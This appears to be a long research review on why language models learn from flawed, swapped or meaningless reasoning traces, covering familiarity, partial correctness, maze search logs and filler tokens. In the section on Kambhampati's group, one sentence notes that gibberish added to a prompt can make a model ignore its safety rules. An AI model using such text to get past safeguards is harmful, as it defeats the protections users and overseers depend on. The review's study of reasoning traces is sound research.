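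Measuring program length makes the disagreement a matter of degree but does not resolve it. A program of 545 bytes was enough to make Olmo3-32B good at GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly 16 bits per parameter, enough for a complete retrained copy of the model, so it is hard to describe the program as merely bringing out a skill the model already had. There is no natural point between these extremes at which eliciting a skill becomes teaching it, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one.

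The argument can also become circular. A supporter can infer that a model already had the skill if it improves after flawed training, and that it lacked the skill if it doesn't. The view is testable only if researchers measure the skill before training and by other means, such as pass@k at large k. Wang and colleagues made a similar point about prompting in 2022, calling for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge. Grade-school arithmetic is an especially poor choice for such tests because almost every pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of it.

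## The case that wrong examples help because they are familiar and partly right

In a December 2025 paper, revised a month later, Chandra and colleagues proposed two reasons why traces with wrong answers help. One is that traces written by another language model are more familiar to the student model than text written by a person, and a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. The other is that a trace with a wrong answer often contains many valid steps, and the student learns from those. If examples only brought out an existing skill, it should hardly matter who wrote them or how many of their steps are sound.

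Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) made the case for familiarity earlier, in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They found that training on model-written answers often gave better results than training on human-written ones, especially in reasoning tasks. Many people attributed this to models' more detailed explanations. Ren and colleagues argued that familiarity also played a part, and that familiar answers did less damage to the student model's other abilities.

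### How to measure familiarity

Researchers call a text close to a model's distribution if the model assigns fairly high probabilities to the text's tokens. Suppose a solution has to include the fact that five eggs are left. The table gives invented probabilities for two ways to write this, treating each word as one token.

| Wording | Probability of each word | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
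| That leaves 5 eggs | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| There remain 5 eggs | 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.99 | 2.7 |

The loss of a word is −log p, as in ordinary training, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Both sentences contain the same arithmetic, and the student assigns the 5 the same probability in each. But the first two words of the second sentence account for 88% of its loss, so training on it would mostly change the student's phrasing.

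Judged by starting loss, which is the average loss on a training set before training begins, model-written traces with wrong answers are about as familiar to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as those with correct answers. Its starting loss was 0.86 on human solutions to competition problems, 0.57 on model-written traces with correct answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers. These losses correspond to a (geometric) average probability per token of 42% for the human text and about 56% for both kinds of model-written text.

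### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Chandra and colleagues trained student models on human solutions, model-written traces with correct answers, and model-written traces with wrong answers. For the model-written traces, they usually had Gemma-2-27B attempt each problem 64 times and used a program to sort the attempts by final answer. Where possible, they randomly chose one correct and one wrong trace per problem.

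The main students were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and some tests also used Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school problems), Countdown, and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). The table gives each student's best accuracy during training, with Gemma-2-27B as the teacher. Countdown comes without human solutions.

| Task and student | Human solutions (%) | Wrong-answer traces (%) | Correct-answer traces (%) |
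|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
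| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Model-written traces with wrong answers are often better training data than correct human solutions. This comparison is mainly about style, because the two sets differ in author, wording, layout and detail as well as in correctness. The human solutions in GSM8K, for example, are terse and contain calculator annotations that repeat each calculation. A trace with a wrong answer can therefore be better training text overall even if its errors do harm.

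Measuring the effect of the errors requires comparing wrong and correct traces from the same teacher. On GSM8K, the difference was at most two points in either direction. Correct traces were 2 to 6 points better on MBPP and 16 to 20 points better on Countdown. Chandra and colleagues accept that correctness matters when the traces come from the same distribution.

The advantage of wrong-answer traces over human solutions is also less impressive on MATH than it looks. With four worked examples in the prompt and no training, Gemma-2-2B and Llama scored 17% and 19%, the same as their best scores after training on human solutions. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set also favours erratic training runs. Averaged over checkpoints, Llama scored 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, which reverses the order in the table.

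The result for Gemma-2-2B is better supported. Over five training runs, the model averaged 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 16.2% with human solutions, and the wrong-answer traces also gave higher scores under all six combinations of batch size and learning rate. Qwen is a clear exception on MATH, where it scored 53% without training. It reached 56% with human solutions, and no set of model-written traces took it higher, even when larger Qwen models wrote them.

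### Rewriting the human solutions

If models learn poorly from human solutions because the style is unfamiliar, rewriting those solutions in a model's style should help. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. On MATH, the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best score from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the teacher's own correct traces. On MBPP, models trained on the paraphrased programs scored 5 to 18 points higher than those trained on the originals.

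The paraphrasing result is the best evidence that style matters, because the paraphrases keep the human author's mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the cause is familiarity, as measured by token probability. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, a fall of about 0.03 in average loss. Starting loss differed by 0.29 between human solutions and correct model-written traces, roughly nine times as much. Yet paraphrasing gave Gemma-2-2B half the benefit of switching to the teacher's traces, and it gave Gemma-2-9B a larger benefit than switching did.

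The two measures may not be directly comparable, since a starting loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.4, not 4. Paraphrasing may also have helped by adding the answer line that the test prompt specifies. In the mathematical example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with this line and the human original does not. A control that added only this line to the human solutions would separate the effect of layout from that of wording.

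### Making the traces steadily worse

To test the role of partial correctness, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions in which every step used invented formulas and faulty reasoning. They mixed these fully flawed traces with traces that reached correct answers, in different proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The retained gain here is measured from a baseline of 12%, the model's score on MATH with no training and no examples in the prompt.

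| Training set | Starting loss | Accuracy (%) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer traces | 0.57 | 23 | 100% |
| Wrong-answer traces | 0.58 | 19 | 64% |
| 25% fully flawed | 0.55 | 18 | 55% |
| 50% fully flawed | 0.59 | 14 | 18% |
| 75% fully flawed | 0.58 | 12 | 0% |
| 100% fully flawed | 0.59 | 8 | −36% |

The starting loss hardly changes from row to row, while accuracy falls by 15 points. The amount of sound reasoning can therefore explain the differences between these training sets, but familiarity cannot. The fully flawed traces were fluent, addressed the right problem and proceeded step by step, yet the student performed worse after training on them than before.

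Ordinary wrong-answer traces did about as well as the mixture with 25% fully flawed traces. That is what one would expect if most of their steps were right. Chandra and colleagues describe a set of traces as a mixture:

P(y | x) = λ P_c(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_e(y | x)

Here λ is the share of correct steps, P_c describes the correct steps and P_e describes the incorrect ones. As λ falls, the student gets less useful training. The formula leaves out how the errors are arranged, although earlier studies distinguished local mistakes from mistakes that spoil every later step. The researchers also did not measure λ across the training sets. Their direct evidence that wrong-answer traces contain sound steps comes from the small sample they read by hand.

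### How wrong the wrong traces are

Researchers running larger experiments also attribute the benefit to valid steps, but one of these experiments reveals a problem with the label "wrong". In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write about 3,600 traces with correct answers and as many with wrong ones, then trained five student models on each set. In mathematics, four students' average scores differed by no more than about two points between the two sets, and the fifth scored 4.5 points lower with the wrong-answer traces. On general reasoning tests, training on the wrong-answer traces gave scores 10 to 15 points higher.

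A wrong-answer trace can be mostly sound, as one of their examples shows. A graph shows the distance a car has covered over five hours, and each unit on the vertical axis stands for 20 miles. The model reads each unit as 40 miles, so it gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. It otherwise follows the graph correctly, divides the total by five hours and checks the total a second way. A student could learn nearly all of a good method from this trace.

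Tian and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors. It labeled 2,599 of 3,660 mathematical traces, or 71%, as grading mistakes, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the grading program had misread a correct answer. If these labels are right, most of the supposedly wrong mathematical traces had correct answers. Gemini may have misjudged many of them. Still, this category undermines the comparison, and Tian and colleagues treat it as one more kind of diversity in the errors.

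They repeated the experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Gemini attributed only 23% of the wrong answers to grading errors. All four Qwen students scored 2 to 5 points higher in general reasoning with correct traces than with wrong ones, though Llama did slightly better with wrong ones. This fits the suspicion that bad grading had made wrong answers look harmless in mathematics. Other experiments that rely on reference answers could have the same problem to some degree.

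In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 correct traces. Adding about 98,000 traces with wrong answers improved the model's general reasoning further. They suggest that the model benefited from correct intermediate steps in these traces, but they did not compare them with an equal number of extra correct traces.

### Why Countdown punishes wrong answers

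Grading mistakes are much less likely on Countdown, because a program can check whether the expression reaches the target. Answers marked wrong there really are wrong, which may partly explain the large gap between the results from correct and wrong traces. Without examples in the prompt, the untrained students solved no puzzles, and measured from that baseline, wrong-answer traces gave 44 to 55% of the gain from correct ones. With four examples in the prompt, the untrained students solved 6 to 16% of puzzles, and measured from those scores, the share is only 23 to 36%.

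Countdown also differs from competition problems in what makes it hard. In a competition problem, a student can learn how to set up an equation from a trace that later drops a minus sign. In Countdown, the individual sums are easy. Most of the difficulty is finding a combination that works, and a failed trace contains no example of one.

Chandra and colleagues give an example with the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86 and the target 57. The model correctly subtracts 42 from 86 to get 44, then notes that 63 − 6 would be 57, but has no way to make the 6. It answers 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which equals 31. The subtraction is correct, but it teaches the student almost nothing it needs.

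Every wrong Countdown trace also ends by offering an expression that misses the target. Scattered errors can average out over thousands of examples, but an error shared by every trace could teach a student to stop without checking. Counting how often the students stop at an expression that misses the target would test this. If they do learn this habit, RL could remove it, because RL rewards only expressions that hit the target. That would help explain why Gandhi and colleagues found wrong Countdown solutions harmless as preparation for RL.

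### Matching the teacher to the student

If familiarity matters, the strongest model may not be the best teacher. Hou and colleagues compared about 15,000 correct traces from Qwen3-14B with a similar number from a version of the student model already trained with RL. The two sets gave similar results in mathematics, but the traces from the RL-trained student gave better results in general reasoning. A mixture with 30% of its traces from Qwen3-14B did better still.

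Some of that advantage may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's traces scored 1.1%, while the other scored 19.4%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the first student must usually have failed to answer in a form the test accepted. Unfamiliar training text may have disrupted its answer format more than its reasoning.

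Similar patterns appear outside mathematics. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that expert-written summaries had median perplexities of 34 to 77, depending on the student model, while summaries by Qwen3-14B had median perplexities of 10 to 19. The Qwen3-14B summaries were the better training material.

Developers can use familiarity to choose training data. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) recommends having each candidate teacher rephrase some problems and picking the teacher whose wording has the lowest loss under the student. A method called GRAPE selects whichever correct trace the student gives the highest probability. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a substitute that takes less compute and uses probabilities already saved from the teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing the student more directly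 by showing it part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it.

However, the most familiar text is not always best. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five student models on 5,000 traces from each of 11 teacher models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, ordered by the average loss it assigned to the traces before being trained on them.

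| Teacher | Average loss | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The best teacher writes traces that are moderately unfamiliar to the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues argue that a good trace contains tokens that the student would seldom choose but still ranks near the top of its options. They divide the average rank of a trace's tokens by their average loss, and a lower ratio is better. A token that ranks second with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so its ratio is 2/2.3, or about 0.9. An obvious token with a probability of 0.9 teaches the student almost nothing and has a ratio of 9.5. A token in 50th place with a probability of 0.001 is too foreign and has a ratio of 7.2. Across the teachers,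 this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the reverse of the result from Yang, Lai and colleagues. They collected correct traces from both teachers for the same 500,000 or so problems. Students reached a much lower training loss on R1's traces (0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6) but learned more from GPT-OSS's. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% after training on R1's traces and 50.5% after training on GPT-OSS's. In the experiment by Yang, Lai and colleagues, the same model had scored 28.1% with R1 and 15.2% with GPT-OSS.

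The amount of data may explain the reversal. With 5,000 traces, a student may spend much of its training adapting to a foreign style, but with 500,000 it has time to adapt and then learn the reasoning. The two groups also used different tests and training settings, so this is only a guess. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the advantage of GPT-OSS to its more direct reasoning, since R1 often jumps to another idea before pursuing the first. This is a difference in structure that a low loss did not reveal. When they removed the R1 traces that branched most often, a student's average rose by as much as 3.6 points.

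### Learning from a model's own text

A model's own output is the most familiar text it can train on, but in theory it should teach the model nothing. If the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, the average SFT gradient is zero, for the same reason that random rewards cancel out. Unfiltered self-training can therefore help only if something, such as the sampling method, makes the training text differ from what the model would normally write.

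In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using an adjusted sampling temperature and excluding unlikely tokens. They then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether the code worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on a programming test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the temperature without this training raised its score to at most 43.5%.

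Their explanation is that only one token works at some points in code, while several approaches are possible at others. Excluding unlikely tokens removes errors at the first kind of point but keeps valid alternatives at the second, and training teaches the model this pattern. The gain on hard problems was even larger with five attempts (from 31.1% to 54.1%), so the model had not settled on one approach.

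*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) reports the opposite result with Qwen3-4B, which became worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered solutions. Training only on solutions that passed the model's own repeated checks raised its coding score by 8.3 points. The two studies used different sampling settings and model versions, so both results may be right. But familiarity alone clearly does not make text safe to train on.

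The results of Chandra and colleagues support the same conclusion. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% on MATH when trained on its own wrong-answer traces, 17% when trained on human solutions, and 19% when trained on wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B. Its own traces presumably contained fewer valid steps than those of the much stronger model, so partial correctness explains this result better than familiarity does.

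Familiar text may be more useful for protecting old skills than for teaching new ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that RL causes less forgetting than SFT mainly because it trains on the model's own samples. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a model had to steer its writing towards a reference answer on hard problems, it produced many tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. Training on this text lowered accuracy by 7%, though the difficulty of the problems may have contributed to the loss.

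### Results that neither reason explains

When Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled the steps of whole traces, each step was still model-written and as sound as before, but the student kept only 16% of the gain. One could reply that a step becomes unlikely when it follows the wrong one, so the shuffled text is no longer familiar. But familiarity would then include the order of the steps, and it would no longer be an alternative to the view that structure matters.

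Their results with corrupted digits raise the opposite problem. Random digits are unlikely under the student model and usually wrong, yet replacing 70% of the digits with random ones preserved nearly two thirds of the gain. The familiar surrounding words and the remaining correct digits may have been enough, but neither hypothesis would have predicted such a small loss.

Results from training on swapped traces are the hardest to explain by partial correctness, because a step that is valid in one problem is usually useless in another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained with traces swapped in from unrelated grade-school problems still correctly answered 82% of problems that resembled the training set, although none of the traces the models wrote was valid.

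## The case that the steps need no meaning

If models can improve when trained on swapped traces, perhaps reasoning steps do not need to mean anything. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has argued this most forcefully. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) agree that models often answer better when they write some text first. But they deny that this text has to be a logical derivation of the answer, or that a reader can treat it as a record of thinking. It may read like sound reasoning only because the training data contained similar passages.

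The argument is that reasoning steps can help a model without having a readable meaning, not that they can never have one. One clear case of helpful but meaningless steps would therefore support this argument, but it would not show that the steps of today's reasoning models are meaningless.

Their own explanation, which they call speculative, is that the text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some added text A such that

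P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

Training teaches the model to write a useful A for each task, and the inequality can hold even if A makes no sense. For example, gibberish in a prompt can make a model ignore its safety rules. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind.

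### A search log that a program can check

Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check step by step, so Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes and a standard search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). For every square it reaches, A* records g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps still to go. Here h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls:

h = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

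The method keeps an open list of squares it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the open square with the lowest g + h, moves it to a closed list, and adds its free neighbours to the open list.

In a three-by-three grid numbered from the bottom left, the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 0), and a wall fills the square between them. The log gives each square's coordinates, then g and h.

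| Log entry | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | The search begins at the start |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | It explores the start and finds a wall to the right |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | The only free neighbour is above, with g + h = 4 |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | It explores that square |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | Going up again gives 6 |
| create 1 1 c2 c2 | Going right gives 4 |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | It explores the square with the lower total |
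| create 1 2 c3 c3 | Going up gives 6 |
| create 2 1 c3 c1 | Going right gives 4 |
| close 2 1 c3 c1 | It explores the square above the goal |
| create 2 2 c4 c2 | Going up gives 6 |
| create 2 0 c4 c0 | Going down reaches the goal, with a total of 4 |
| close 2 0 c4 c0 | The search ends |

The log serves as the reasoning trace, and the route (up, right, right, down) is the answer. A program can check a model's trace by replaying it. It rejects the trace if an entry refers to a wall, creates a square that is not next to the one just closed, or closes a square that is not on the open list. It also rejects the trace if it never closes the goal or if its route differs from the model's answer. The listed errors don't include closing a square when another has a lower total, so a trace can be valid without being a perfect run of A*.

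### Half a million mazes with the wrong working

Valmeekam and colleagues based their models on the design of a small Qwen model, with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. They trained the models from scratch, starting with random parameter values. The main training set had 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops.

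Three models trained on mazes and their correct routes. One saw nothing else, another also saw the A* log for each maze, and the third saw the log for a different maze. Another two models trained on mazes with walls scattered at random, where loops are possible. The researchers tested all five on 1,000 mazes of each kind, including caves made by a random digging process. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a legal route to the goal.

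| Training examples | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (long corridors) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, routes only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

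On Wilson mazes, swapped traces gave 105% of the gain that correct traces gave over the model trained only on routes. Their 3.4-point lead over correct traces could be due to chance in the choice of test mazes or in training. The much larger lead for random walls is more reliable, because it was still 22 points when the researchers repeated the training from different starting parameters. But the table has no routes-only model for that training set, so the swapped traces may have contributed little to the 89.1% score, and the correct traces may have lowered their model's score.

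The errors suggest how correct traces could do that. Across the test mazes, 36% of responses from the Wilson model trained on correct traces contained a malformed log entry, compared with 10% from the one trained on swapped traces. Some responses reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a route. To write a correct log, a model has to track the maze's walls, and an unfamiliar maze can lead it into errors before it reaches the answer. A model trained on swapped traces can write much the same log for any maze. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the correct-trace model on 100 grids with no maze. A* solves such grids almost at once, but the model found a route in only 5 of them.

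The design of the swapped set also shows where its model's answers must come from. If x is the maze, t the trace and y the route, the swapping makes t independent of the other two:

p(t | x) = p(t) and p(y | x, t) = p(y | x)

The first equation means that the best way to predict a trace is to ignore the maze. The second means that the trace contains no information about the route, so the model has to find the route in its internal activations. It has learned to imitate search logs and to solve mazes, but it does not solve them by carrying out the search that the log describes.

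Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes found the route after an invalid trace. This was rare on Wilson mazes, where 97.7% of the correct routes followed a valid trace, but more common on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500, and only 51.8% of those solutions had a valid trace. A single bad entry among thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid, though, so the model may still have used the correct entries.

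### Reinforcement learning improved routes without repairing traces

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied RL to the same models, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each had trained on. The table gives each model's results on that kind of maze.

| Model | Routes found before RL (%) | Routes found after RL (%) | Valid traces among correct routes before RL (%) | Valid traces among correct routes after RL (%) |
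|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model trained on swapped Wilson traces ended up solving almost every Wilson maze, even though the traces it wrote were irrelevant to the mazes. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points while trace validity fell by nearly half. RL rewards the answer, so it does not directly encourage valid traces. But it does not always destroy their validity, as the Wilson model trained on correct traces shows.

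### Mixing correct and swapped traces

On a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered when all of them were swapped. It was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With all of them swapped, it was at least as high as with correct traces. If traces helped only through their meaning, accuracy should have kept falling. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness.

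The mixed sets also gave the model fewer examples of each kind of trace, which might explain the dip. Multiplying the accuracy by the share of valid traces shows how the models solved the mazes:

| Share of traces swapped | Solved with a valid trace (% of all mazes) | Solved with an invalid trace (% of all mazes) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54.9 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 50.2 | 11.6 |
| 75% | 18.2 | 41.8 |

The models seem to have learned two methods, one that follows a proper search and one that finds the route without it, each from only part of the data. Training a model on 25,000 correct traces alone would show how much of the dip comes from having fewer examples.

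Inconsistency also did not hurt performance after RL. The three models reached 82.5%, 87.9% and 91.2%, and the one with the most swapped traces scored highest.

### A pretrained model did not need the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, which had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* log written in English sentences.

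| Training examples | Wilson (%) | Kruskal (%) | Depth-first (%) | Caves (%) | Random walls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Routes only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces again led to high accuracy, though none of the traces was valid. But the model trained on routes alone did slightly better on Wilson mazes, so the swapped traces didn't help there. In caves, the model trained on swapped traces scored 23 points below the routes-only model. Correct traces, by contrast, raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points over routes alone, so the content of the traces did help this model on one kind of unfamiliar maze.

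The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes and needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain the near-perfect scores from training on routes alone, but it would make the replication a poor test of whether a model can learn from meaningless steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their group's question-answering study, in which Llama and Qwen models did better when trained on incorrect traces with correct answers than when trained on correct traces. The answers may account for all the improvement, so such a result needs a comparison with training on the answers alone, as the maze replication shows.

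### Grade-school problems in which swapped traces were worse than none

Members of the same group made that comparison in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh's manatees. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. A program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

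| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

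The 82% accuracy with swapped traces is less impressive given that accuracy was 88% with no traces. Most of the correct answers with swapped traces were also on easy problems. The model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a trace matters for generalisation, which limits what one can infer from the maze results.

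The scrambled traces better support the view of Kambhampati's group. The researchers jumbled the tokens in the opening sentences, leaving names, numbers and symbols in a meaningless order. Scrambling 30% of the sentences made every trace unreadable at the start, and the checker rejected them all. Yet on problems with 15 operations, the model with scrambled traces was right three times as often as the model without traces.

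This shows that a trace can help even when a person cannot follow it. But a scrambled trace still contains the problem's names and values, and a model may be able to use them in any order. A swapped trace, by contrast, is readable but irrelevant to the problem. Relevance alone was not enough, however, because the model did worse with every sentence scrambled than with no trace.

### Extra computation at meaningless tokens

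One possible reason swapped traces helped so much in the first maze experiment is that every extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. A language model passes each token through the same stack of layers, and each position can use what the layers below have computed at earlier positions. In a model with L layers, n extra tokens add n × L layer computations. But the longest chain of dependent steps is still L layers, because a meaningless token cannot carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Extra tokens should therefore help most with work the model can do in parallel.

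Researchers test whether the steps need meaning by replacing them with filler tokens, such as rows of dots, that carry no information about the problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Small models could learn to use filler, but only with special training on tasks that split into parallel parts.

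Some later models benefit from filler tokens without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked models to answer mathematics problems without reasoning first. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well. Filler gave GPT-4.1 no significant gain and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 32%, although Gemini improved when the prompt repeated the problem.

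*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for 13 models. The table gives some of their scores with and without counting from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler (%) | Arithmetic, filler (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | Multiplication, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
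| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Smaller models are just as inconsistent. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that several of them answered multiple-choice questions better with filler. In the same paper, more than 64 padding tokens made all but one perform much worse.

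The clearest evidence that models compute something at filler tokens comes from their activations. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and found that adding filler dots raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. They could read intermediate results from the model's activations at the dots. Copying those activations from one problem to another changed the answer in 35% of cases, which shows that they influence the result. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, so most of the changes disrupted the original answer without transferring the other one.

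Extra computation does not explain every gain from filler. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues kept information about the question from reaching the filler positions, so the model could not have been working on the problem there. Filler still helped. It may also change how the model distributes its attention, or indicate the kind of answer to give.

Training does not reliably produce the effect either. Baherwani and colleagues tried both SFT and RL on Qwen3-235B, and neither gave it a lasting advantage from filler at test time. Gandhi and colleagues found that priming Llama with filler of the same length as the behavioural traces hardly helped. Brauer and colleagues describe a more positive result with special "pause" tokens, which improved models when they were present throughout pretraining but gave mixed results when researchers added them only in fine-tuning. *Thinking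 Without Words* (2026) also treats extra positions as places where a model can learn to store information.

The maze experiments lack the equivalent control, which would train a model on 500,000 mazes with a few thousand dots in place of each search log. If that model also solved about 80% of Wilson mazes, the likely explanation would be the extra computation that the dots allow. In the word problems, matching the length of a swapped trace to the number of operations made no difference, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

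### Practice from irrelevant logs

The blank models may instead have learned how grids work from the swapped traces. Every A* log shows that (1, 1) is next to (2, 1), that costs rise by one with each step, and that a search spreads through neighbouring squares. These facts hold in any maze, so a model can learn them just as well from a log of the wrong maze. A log is also much longer than a route, so the model has many more tokens to learn from during SFT.

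This would explain why swapped traces added 73 points for a model that started with random parameters but nothing for Qwen3-8B, which had presumably learned about coordinates in pretraining. The word problems fit this explanation less easily, because swapped traces didn't help there even though the models started from scratch and had to learn an unusual kind of arithmetic. But those models constantly received new problems, so they may have had enough practice. Training a randomly initialized model first on search logs and then on routes alone would test the explanation without requiring the model to write a log before its answer.

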